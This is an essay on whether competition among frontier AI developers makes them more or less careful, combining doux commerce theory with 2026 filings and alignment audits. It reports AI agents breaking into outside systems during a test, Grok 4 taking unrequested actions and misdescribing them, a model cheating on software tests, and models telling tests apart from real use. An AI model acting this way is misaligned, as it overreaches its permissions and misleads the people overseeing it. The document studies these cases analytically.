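# Whether competition among AI developers moderates or intensifies risky conduct

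## How AI developers compete and what risky conduct means

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, capital, computing power, staff and technical leadership. Their models can do harm. Criminals can use them for fraud or cyberattacks, and the models sometimes act in ways nobody intended. Economists, executives and safety researchers disagree about whether competition makes these companies more or less careful about such harm.

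### The companies and what they compete for

At the end of 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls them the dominant builders of the models on which other software companies depend. Meta is weaker, as is xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX earlier in the year. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies' models. Chinese firms such as Moonshot publish open models, which anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI puts such models only about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

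Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the leading group has already shrunk to Anthropic and Google, because OpenAI loses far more money and will find it harder to go public. This conclusion may be premature, since the ranking has reversed within a year and could do so again. *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's.

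OpenAI and Anthropic first competed for customers with chatbots, where OpenAI led. They then competed with coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Both companies now also sell agents for general office work, and both have cut prices. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, though the figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, which means a late release would reduce its revenue almost immediately.

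Developing new models requires capital, and the stock market has become the largest source of it. SpaceX listed in June 2026. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI is aiming to list in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI vs SpaceX IPO*. Pejic puts Anthropic's total raise at $107 billion, including a private sale of shares alongside the listing. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on the companies to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

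Much of the money goes to computing power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company first sells shares to the American public, describes the company's commitments and worries in unusual detail. An amended version listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, while many of these costs are fixed, so slow growth would hurt the company. Some of its suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for access to chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google, another rival, owns about 13.7 percent of Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*.

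Developers also compete for staff, and safety practices can help attract them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for.

### Ordinary competition and a race for one prize

In ordinary competition for customers, a developer that falls behind loses some sales and can win them back with its next model. In a race for one large prize, most of the value goes to whoever finishes first, and second place may be worth very little.

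The most likely candidate for such a prize is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help. The first company to achieve it might get far ahead of its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. The filing also treats self-improvement as a danger. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it shows that at least some informed observers think the companies are competing for a prize as well as for near-term sales.

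The distinction affects how much a developer expects to lose by delaying a release for more testing. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a month of sales is a little under $6 billion. In an ordinary market, a developer can weigh the fraction of that sum it would lose during a month of extra testing against the customers it would lose if an untested model did damage. If its managers instead believe that month will decide who first builds self-improving AI, they are weighing the testing against most of the industry's future profits, and few fines or lost contracts would be large enough to change their decision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on formal models in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

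The strength of the effect also depends on competitive pressure, which is how much more effort changes a developer's chance of winning. If two companies are level, saving a month by skipping a test can decide which one wins, but a company with a two-year lead gains almost nothing by skipping it.

People who disagree about competition often have different contests in mind. Amodei discusses two, one among companies and one with authoritarian states. He calls the commercial race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because others do or may, "very real". He contrasts it with a race to the top, in which companies raise their standards to match or beat one another, and he relies on ordinary market pressure from recruits, customers and press coverage to drive it. When he explains why Anthropic should not simply stop, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful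 AI first.

### The conduct at issue

Risky conduct is a choice by a developer that raises the chance of harm to users or others, whether or not harm results. Skipping a test can be risky even if the model turns out to do no damage. Damage alone doesn't show that a developer's conduct was risky, because a model can do damage even after months of testing.

The length of testing is the clearest case. Before a release, developers check whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a shorter check will usually find less. Longer testing can also miss dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to guide, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so such abilities could go unnoticed. Anthropic has acknowledged that new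 models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies preparing to go public commonly disclose many risks, so the admission is evidence that Anthropic thinks this could happen, not that it has cut a test short.

Developers also choose when to start training a model and when to release it. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model (the first large stage of building it) until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) had called for the whole field to slow down.

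Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do and who may use it, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, and customer identity checks. They can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In a passage of the S-1 that Yeni Şafak quotes, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't use them.

A company can also create risk by designing a product to maximise how much people use it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points to two statements in the filing. Anthropic describes individual users, who try Claude on their own and then press for it at work, as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". It also concedes that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development are "not yet fully understood". Together, the statements show why a company might want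 more use before anyone knows its effects, though neither shows that Anthropic designed Claude to be habit-forming.

The last kind of conduct is keeping or dropping safety promises. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish one. The promises are typically conditional. For example, a company may promise to add specified protections if a model turns out to be able to help novices build biological weapons. Some promises go further. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model in the highest risk category until safeguards meet a set standard, and Meta's rules out releasing a model even at the second-highest level. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company under pressure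 can usually rewrite its own. They are easier to study than a decision to test for two weeks instead of six, because they are dated and public and such decisions rarely are.

### Four economic terms

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the company and its customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was running the test, so the harm to those companies was an externality. OpenAI bore some of the harm itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Externalities can also be good. When a developer spends money to make its model safer, every business that builds on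 the model benefits.

First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share a company gains by releasing first. The same logic applies to raising money. When Anthropic filed for its listing before OpenAI, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the expected reward as an immediate edge in securing chips, data centres and talent.

Market structure means how many firms compete and how customers and resources are divided among them. In AI, counting firms can be misleading because the leading developers also sell applications that compete with their own customers' products. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy the popular coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Ramzanali and Wheeler treat this as an abuse of a supplier's power over a dependent business.

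Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. It can turn an externality back into a cost for the company, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay. Beyond that limit, a larger disaster does not increase the company's losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

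Bengio and colleagues use several of these ideas to explain why a market may supply too little safety, a problem economists call a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace. Many victims are also third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to that person.

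The same authors write that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They are unsure whether existing liability law can correct this, since it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. In their heading, they state without qualification that competition intensifies the trade-off between speed and safety, but in the text beneath it they explain what a cautious firm stands to lose and do not estimate how much testing any developer has given up.

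### Why cause is hard to show

Estimating how competition affects a frontier developer would require comparing it with a similar company that has no rivals, but every leading developer has rivals.

Comparing developers with one another does not isolate the effect of competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face much the same market, and differences in their conduct may come from their founders, finances or legal form. Google, for example, also has income from search and advertising, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Comparing earlier years with later ones is not much better, because rivalry, revenue and model capabilities all grew over the same period.

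Anthropic's delay in training its next model can be interpreted in several ways. Someone who trusts markets can argue that the newly listed company was protecting its reputation. Someone who fears a race can reply that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead and had just raised $107 billion. Or its managers may have been worried and would have delayed training even without competitors.

Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information remains undisclosed.

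An experiment could compare how people behave with and without a rival, but not every experiment on AI races does so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two participants always compete under the same rules, while the researchers vary how much a player loses by taking risks. This design can show how people behave in a race, but not how they would have behaved without one.

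There are three positions on how competition affects risky conduct. The first is that competition moderates it, because buyers, investors and courts punish companies that cause harm. The second is that competition intensifies it by rewarding whoever takes more risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unrestrained race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The third is that the result depends on who can see the harm and who pays for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) fits this third view, since in its model competition pushes firms to spend more on safety but also shrinks the profits that fund that spending.

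## The argument that commerce softens conduct

The view that competition makes companies more careful comes from an older argument that trade makes people and rulers milder and more predictable. Historians call this argument doux commerce, French for "gentle commerce." Its eighteenth-century supporters largely wanted a way to restrain kings, who could start wars and seize property with little to stop them.

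### Trade as a restraint on rulers

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) that gentle manners and commerce almost always occur together. His word, *moeurs*, can mean manners or morals. An older English translation has "agreeable manners", while *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (2024), a new translation of the same chapters, has "gentle morals". These claims are quite different, because someone with excellent manners can still do great harm.

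Montesquieu thought trade produced a sense of "exact justice", which keeps people from robbing one another but also makes them less willing to give anything away. In the most commercial countries, he complained, people charge for even small acts of kindness. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Enlightenment*, a sympathetic modern account, explains that he cared more about preventing the worst conduct than about encouraging the best. For AI developers, the equivalent claim would be that the market stops the most reckless releases, even if it makes no company admirable.

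Montesquieu's most detailed example is the bill of exchange, a paper order that let a merchant have money paid out in another country. Medieval kings had repeatedly robbed Jewish merchants, sometimes by torturing them, and Montesquieu believed that these merchants invented the bill to protect their wealth. Historians now treat that origin story as a legend, but his argument doesn't depend on who invented the bill. Once merchants could move their wealth out of reach, a king who seized property drove away the trade that enriched him. Rulers therefore had to govern more moderately than they would have chosen to. Montesquieu concluded that people are fortunate when their interests require them to be humane even though their passions prompt them to be wicked.

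In *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy* (1767), the Scottish economist James Steuart gave a fuller account of why a powerful ruler would hold back. He began the book while in exile as a Jacobite, a supporter of the deposed Stuart kings, according to *The Jacobite Groundwork of James Steuart's Political Economy* (Gallagher, 2025). Steuart argued that because a modern state depends on taxes on buying, selling and manufacturing, it can influence its subjects' daily business far more than any ancient despot could, but only if it uses that power in a regular way. He therefore called the modern economy "the most effectual bridle ever was invented against the folly of despotism". He compared the old kind of authority to a wedge, which can split wood or stone and be thrown aside and picked up again, and the new kind to a watch, which breaks if anyone handles it roughly or uses it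 for anything but telling the time.

Arbitrary rule damages the economy because people stop investing when they can't tell what the ruler will do next. In Steuart's view, irregular taxes ruin industry more surely than high ones. Merchants can plan around a heavy tax they know about in advance, but sudden demands make them hide their money, which leads the ruler to seize whatever he can still see. Steuart also thought that princes had limited their own power by accident. They promoted trade to become rich and to frighten their neighbours, and discovered only later that they had put much of the wealth, and so the power, in their subjects' hands.

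### From steady motives to predictable conduct

The economist Albert Hirschman collected these scattered arguments in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). According to his *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the early writers assumed that sermons had little effect on most people, so they looked for an existing motive that could serve the same purpose as morality. They settled on the desire for gain.

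The argument starts from the claim that this desire is steady. A prince who wants glory may go to war over an insult and lose interest a year later, while a merchant wants much the same thing every day. Hirschman found that many writers of the period praised interest as constant and predictable. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim later disagreed with them, holding that nothing is less constant than interest. Both views can be right, because a steady motive can lead to different conduct as prices change. A company that always wants profit will test its products carefully while buyers pay for it to do so, and may stop when they no longer do.

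Steady motives are supposed to make people predictable enough for others to deal with them. A supplier can safely extend credit to a merchant he knows wants to be paid next year as well as this year, but not to one who may abandon his business tomorrow for a duel or a crusade.

Repeated dealing then rewards honesty. Hirschman complains that eighteenth-century writers rarely explained how this happens. The most detailed account he could find is in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard wrote that a trader flees vice, or at least looks decent and serious, because a scandal would damage his credit. Ricard thus concedes that the trader may only appear honest. This hardly affects a lender who can inspect the goods and the accounts, but it matters a great deal to one who can't.

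The German sociologist Georg Simmel added that competitors fight each other for customers' favour, and so have to study what customers want, sometimes before the customers know it themselves. This is the strongest reason in the older literature for thinking that competition itself, and not just trade, makes companies considerate, specifically towards customers. Whether AI developers' customers demand safety is a separate question.

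The last step in the argument is that people who disrupt trade also harm themselves. Montesquieu argued that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one needs to buy and the other needs to sell. A king who attacks his trading partner loses a supplier or a market.

Later writers defended more modest versions of the argument. In his *General Theory* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes thought it better that a man should "tyrannize over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". He suggested that business gives dangerous people a relatively harmless outlet, though he allowed that wealth is sometimes a route to power over others. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished capitalism from greed, which he thought had existed in every kind of society. He wrote that capitalism might even be a rational tempering of greed, because a business that seeks profit year after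 year has to calculate and restrain itself.

Keynes's version is harder to apply to AI than it looks, because it depends on money and power over other people being alternatives. A frontier developer that built AI able to do most human work, or to break into most computer systems, would gain both at once.

### Slavery and the chartered companies

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx used the phrase "doux commerce" ("gentle commerce") with bitter irony. He applied it to Dutch colonial rule in Java, where he reported that the population of the province of Banyuwangi fell from more than 80,000 in 1750 to 18,000 in 1811.

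Hirschman concedes that commercial expansion was often violent before the nineteenth century, but says Europeans inflicted most of the violence on people in Africa, Asia and America. He thinks the thesis that commerce softens conduct went out of fashion only when the Industrial Revolution brought similar upheaval to Europe. If so, the thesis lasted as long as it did partly because its supporters overlooked the people whom trade hurt most.

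Montesquieu's own chapters contain an example. Shortly after praising the new moderation of European rulers, he mentions that voyages to Africa became necessary "to furnish us with men to labour in the mines" and fields of America. He attacks slavery elsewhere in the book, but in his history of commerce he treats it as another branch of trade.

Montesquieu also treated the great trading companies more favorably than his argument justified. Governments gave these companies, the largest of which were the Dutch and English East India Companies, a monopoly over trade with a region and often the power to govern it and wage war there. Montesquieu praised nations for having wisely given "a kind of sovereignty to companies of merchants". Yet he had also told the story of the Byzantine emperor Theophilus, who burned a ship carrying merchandise for his wife because he thought an emperor should not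 take trade away from poor men. Montesquieu thought the emperor should also have asked who would make rulers keep their contracts if they took over trade. The same question applies to chartered companies, which often ran the courts and the army in the territory they governed.

Defenders of doux commerce reply that conquest and slavery were not commerce in the relevant sense, because the victims had neither the protection of law nor the freedom to refuse. The Fraser Institute makes roughly this distinction, saying that trade taught European states moderation at home and with one another but did not moderate their conduct in Africa and the New World. Montesquieu supports part of the reply with his argument that the Portuguese viceroy ruined trade at Goa by granting exclusive privileges. The privileges kept changing hands, so the public had no confidence in the holders, and no holder had a reason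 to leave the business in good condition for the next one.

The reply works reasonably well for the companies, which were monopolies backed by soldiers. It works less well for the slave trade, where many merchants competed, honoured their contracts and had access to good courts. In 1781, the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw more than 130 enslaved Africans into the sea, and the owners claimed compensation from their insurers for lost cargo. A London jury found for the owners. A higher court ordered a new trial, but the case remained a dispute about insurance. The merchants and insurers had an orderly way to settle their disagreement under a law that gave the people on the ship no standing.

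The reply therefore saves the thesis by narrowing it to conduct towards people who can refuse a deal, take their business elsewhere or go to court. Commerce does not soften conduct towards people outside the transaction, who bear the externalities. AI companies' customers are inside the transaction. Hugging Face was outside it when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, although it could at least complain publicly and hire lawyers. Someone harmed by a weapon that a criminal built with a model's help would be much further outside.

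### Markets that erode morals, or are too weak to improve them

Other critics accept that commerce needs honest people but doubt that it produces them. Hirschman calls this the self-destruction thesis. The economist Fred Hirsch gave its best-known modern version in 1976, when he argued that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and a sense of obligation, which people learned largely from religion and older communities. He thought that a society that teaches everyone to pursue private advantage erodes these virtues and has no way to replace them.

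Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Its safety may depend on engineers who report problems even when doing so delays a release and costs them money. If they learned that habit in universities or in an earlier, less commercial period of the field, a company under competitive pressure could rely on it for years before anyone noticed that newer staff didn't share it.

Hirschman himself thinks both processes happen together. Regular trade builds some trust and empathy, but it also spreads calculation into parts of life that used to be free of it. He compares this to a firm that has income and expenses at the same time. His view turns a philosophical dispute into a question of which effect is larger, in which market and for whom. The eighteenth-century texts can't answer that question, and neither can Hirschman's essay, which compares theories and contains no measurements. Economists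 have since tried to measure how exposure to markets affects people's morals.

Other writers thought markets were too weak to restrain conduct. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist writing during the First World War, still believed that the calculating spirit of business was incompatible with war. He blamed the war on the remnants of an older aristocratic order that prized heroism, which capitalism had not been strong enough to displace. This explanation is suspiciously convenient, because a defender of commerce can excuse any bad outcome by finding a non-commercial motive behind it. But it does identify a way the mechanism could fail. The pursuit of profit may not make the people who run large companies cautious if they admire glory more than careful calculation.

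The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville thought that people absorbed in their private business have "only a crude idea" of their own interest, because they neglect the most important part of it, which is to remain their own masters. Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* ends with this kind of warning. As Public Books' *B-Sides* summarises the danger, people who value comfort and calm above freedom may accept a despot for as long as the stock market keeps rising. Trade restrains the powerful only if merchants, voters and courts are willing to challenge those who break the rules, and a public that enjoys a useful and profitable technology may prefer not to challenge them.

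### What makes commerce orderly

The founders of the doux commerce thesis thought that merchants needed restraints to behave well. Montesquieu wrote that the freedom of commerce is not a power for merchants "to do what they please". He pointed out that England, the freest trading nation of his day, placed many restrictions on its merchants, such as a ban on exporting wool. He also wanted debts to be enforced more harshly in business than in private life. He approved of the ancient Athenian law that stopped creditors from seizing debtors themselves, but he thought merchants should be an exception because they have to trust one another with large sums at short notice. He thought commercial courts should decide cases quickly, since traders do new business every day. He admired a law in Geneva that kept the children of bankrupts out of public office until they had paid their father's debts.

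Steuart asked for something similar from the state. He defined freedom as living under general and well-known laws that don't depend on any person's changing will. The law has to bind the ruler as well as the merchant, or nobody will risk long-term investment.

Orderly commerce also depends on repeated dealing. In the textbook model of perfect competition, huge numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers trade at prices that none of them can influence, so they have no reason to negotiate, complain or get to know each other. Hirschman concludes that the social ties that are supposed to civilise people form only where real markets fall short of this model. By this reasoning, more competition could mean less softening of conduct. An AI customer who can switch models in an afternoon can punish a careless developer quickly, but has little reason to learn how that developer tests its models or to press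 it to improve.

Finally, commerce softens conduct only if the other party can see that conduct. Ricard's trader behaved well because his acquaintances would hear about it if he didn't.

When cheating may go undetected, either good courts or the prospect of a long relationship can still make honesty pay. Suppose a merchant earns $10 a year from a regular customer and could gain $50 by cheating him once. If the customer is certain to find out and leave, honesty pays as long as the merchant expects more than five further years of business, ignoring interest. If the customer has only an even chance of finding out, the merchant must expect more than ten. If a court would also make a merchant who is caught repay the $50, the threshold falls back to five.

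Now suppose the $50 would let the merchant drive out every rival. The customer could then no longer threaten to go elsewhere, and only the court would still restrain the merchant. A race for one large prize undermines the doux commerce argument in the same way, by removing the future dealings that made honesty profitable.

AI developers meet some of the conditions better than others. They sell to the same businesses repeatedly, and a model that deletes a client's files will quickly get a bad reputation. But customers can't easily see that a test was shortened or that managers ignored a warning, and liability covers ordinary damage better than catastrophe. The older argument is therefore most convincing for frequent, visible harm to paying customers. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because customers can't punish a developer for one by switching to a competitor the next year.

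### Profit, glory and being first

Asimov Addendum's May 2026 essay *The Third Artificial Intelligence* applies Hirschman directly to AI. It begins with a question from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, about whether markets will continue to discipline the state or the state will discipline markets. The essay adds AI as a possible third force. It accepts that commerce did restrain rulers for a time and that bond markets still limit government spending. But it argues that trade did not tame merchants' passions as Montesquieu's contemporaries had hoped. Success "turned the greatest of merchants into princes", with the same appetites as earlier princes.

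This challenge is serious because it concerns the first step of the mechanism. A company head who wants glory or dominion has the erratic motives that commerce was supposed to replace. But Asimov Addendum offers no evidence about the motives of any particular AI executive, and it combines this charge with a different one, that companies relentlessly maximise shareholder value and obey financial markets completely. Such a company has too much calculation and too little passion. The distinction matters in practice because a large enough fine should change the plans of a company that calculates, while a leader who wants a place in history may simply pay it.

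The essay's argument about enforcement is stronger. It quotes the economist Bill Janeway, who argues that limiting the use of generative AI in the United States would first require rebuilding the government's ability to act. If he is right, one of the conditions for orderly commerce was already weak when the industry began to grow.

AI leaders' statements suggest a mixture of motives. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that he owned no shares in the company and did the work because he loved it. In a January 2025 essay, he wrote that OpenAI loved its products but that "we are here for the glorious future". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, sounded more like someone seeking glory over a rival when he launched an AI search engine to compete with Google in February 2023, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". That was partly showmanship, and executives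 generally have good reasons not to describe themselves as greedy, so none of these remarks is strong evidence on its own.

Another motive, distinct from profit and glory, is to keep a particular rival from developing AI first. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later became public in a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI and thought it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. This is close to the replacement argument, the claim that refusing to do something harmful achieves nothing because a competitor will do it. Amodei's case against Anthropic simply stopping also depends on who would otherwise be first, though his concern is authoritarian states. Even when held sincerely and without vanity, such a view weakens the restraint that commerce is supposed to provide, because someone who expects disaster if the wrong side wins will accept large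 losses of customers and share value to prevent it.

Even a developer that cared only about money might not be cautious. Montesquieu noticed that merchants in secure republics were bolder than those under kings, because they were confident of keeping what they had and so risked it to get more. He had also heard in Holland that whaling voyages usually lost money. The Dutch kept sending ships, partly because the shipbuilders and riggers who invested in the voyages profited from fitting them out. Some AI investors are in the same position, such as Google, which owns part of Anthropic and also sells it computing power. Montesquieu called whaling a kind of lottery, and thought that even prudent people enjoy gambling when they can't see what they may lose, including their fortunes and their lives.

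## The argument that customers and investors reward safety

The modern market case is that a developer can profit from aligning its models even if its managers care only about money. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, and much of what makes it aligned also makes it a better product. A business that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions, describe its own work truthfully and leave other people's files alone.

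### Falling misalignment scores

Rinehart (2026) makes this case in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He agrees that AI companies are racing, but argues that the race has led them towards alignment because pressure to release new models gave them a strong incentive to build better tools for catching bad behaviour. He cites automated audits in which misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable.

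The audits use Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher first writes a short description of a situation. In an example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an AI system that advises on medical treatment finds a memo revealing that the hospital shuts down systems that favour expensive treatments. The system can also switch off the hospital's monitoring. An AI model called the auditor plays the hospital administrator, makes up the files and software, and talks to the model under test over many turns. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on 36 qualities, such as deception and self-preservation. The broadest of these, "misaligned behavior", covers anything that might be concerning.

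In the first round, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 situations. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year before GPT-5, was among the worst. The scores depend largely on which situations the researchers chose, so they are useful mainly for comparing models, and a score of 0.15 doesn't mean that a model misbehaved 15 percent of the time. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some AI judges favour models from their own family, and averaged the scores of five judges from three developers to reduce the effect.

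Rinehart takes the trend from Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and that Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the comparison with 70 new situations and more realistic settings. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most newer models again did better than their predecessors, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performing best.

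The trend became less steady later in 2026. Claude Opus 5 got the best audit score of any Anthropic model up to that point, but Mythos 5.1, released in September, did slightly worse than Opus 5, though better than the earlier Mythos 5. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. So a model can do better than its predecessor in the audit while its developer becomes more worried. Rinehart had written that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as capabilities grow.

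The bigger difficulty is that falling scores don't show that competition caused the decline, though it probably helped. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on software tests, and customers who pay for working code won't tolerate that for long. But he also recalls becoming nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about the direction of the field, which suggests that some of the safety work came from researchers' own fears. Those researchers might have done much the same work at a company with no rivals.

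Rinehart also makes an exception for xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether" without explaining why. In the January audit, xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them to the user. Grok 4 was several months older than the two leading models, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, xAI sold to many of the same customers as OpenAI and faced the same rivals. If competition were enough to produce alignment, it should have done so at xAI too. A defender of markets can reply that xAI has fallen behind commercially, but that could have many other causes.

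Rinehart takes a second argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance which measures will make us safer, so society has to find out by trying things and correcting its mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier. If this is right, several competing developers that release models often may learn faster than one careful developer that releases rarely. The argument is strong for mistakes that people notice and survive, but much weaker for a mistake so large that no further correction is possible.

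### Whether anyone could sell an unaligned model

Some supporters go further and argue that a company will not be able to sell very powerful AI unless it can show that the AI is aligned. No large business would put a model in charge of its operations if the model might break the law. The developer's directors would hesitate to approve a release while newspapers were reporting that experts feared a disaster, and governments would step in, much as a drug regulator would reject a medicine with a similar chance of causing mass deaths. On this view, even a company that cares only about winning should invest heavily in alignment, because building the model first is worth little if a rival is allowed to deploy one first.

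This argument relies largely on governments and public opinion, and fairly little on customers. That makes it a prediction about politics, and it could be wrong because officials might react late or react strongly to the wrong thing. If safety is rewarded, developers also have a reason to convince people that a model is safe, which is cheaper than making it safe if those people can't tell the difference.

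A company can also use a model without selling it. Developers use their own models to write code and help with research, so an unaligned model that no customer would accept could still help to build the next one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI was running, so customers' buying decisions could not have prevented the break-in.

A related claim is that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' personal values will. Companies that ignore what customers want usually lose to competitors that don't, and the law limits them all. If so, people who worry about AI should focus less on the character of chief executives and more on laws and market structure.

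Supporters of this claim concede that training AI costs so much that only a few companies may survive, which would make it harder for customers to leave a bad one. They also assume that researchers will solve the technical problem of making a model behave as intended, and that there will be no single first general AI whose owner gets far ahead of everyone else. The last assumption matters most here because it means that companies compete for customers as in an ordinary market, rather than race for one prize. Even where customers do shape a model's behaviour, they may want flattery or help with something that hurts other people.

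### The race to the top

Anthropic's version of the market case is the "race to the top", and Amodei expects recruits, customers and the press to drive it. Once rivals copy a responsible practice, the company that introduced it loses its advantage, but standards have risen across the industry, and any company that wants to stand out has to find the next improvement.

Petri shows how this might work in practice. Anthropic published the tool so that anyone could run it on any model, including Anthropic's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used it. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the industry would see its results as neutral. A public score lets a buyer compare two developers, and gives the one with the worse score something to fix. Leike's finding that GPT-5.2 was about as aligned as Opus 4.5 is consistent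 with OpenAI trying to keep up, but also with both companies having learned the same techniques around the same time.

A company that shares a safety method helps everyone but loses its lead. It could profit for longer by keeping the method secret, but its rivals would stay less safe. The race to the top therefore works best when a company is rewarded quickly, through reputation or recruiting, before rivals start copying it.

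Pressure from customers and investors also does little to restrain the least careful company. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that we are only as safe as the least safe model. Since developers now work in several countries, he wants researchers to invent safety techniques so good that using them becomes a competitive advantage. This is a sensible goal, and some techniques already meet it, such as those that stop a model from cheating on a programming task. A filter that refuses dangerous biology questions seems less likely to attract customers, since most of them never ask such questions and are occasionally annoyed when the filter blocks a harmless one.

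### A proof that competition can protect the user

The most precise version of the market argument is mathematical. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do about as well with several misaligned AI models as with a single perfectly aligned one.

In Collina and colleagues' setup, a user has to choose an action, such as a treatment for a patient, and the AI providers know things that would help her choose. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does. The providers first commit to how their models will converse, which represents training and releasing them. The user knows how each model behaves and uses them as well as she can. The paper studies the equilibria, the situations in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

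The result assumes that some weighted average of the providers' preferences is close to the user's own, although no single provider's preferences have to be. Formally, her utility function, which gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1, must lie near the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the providers' utility functions. If the largest remaining gap is ε, her expected utility in any equilibrium is at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. In the version that needs the fewest other assumptions, she compares the providers and signs up with the best one.

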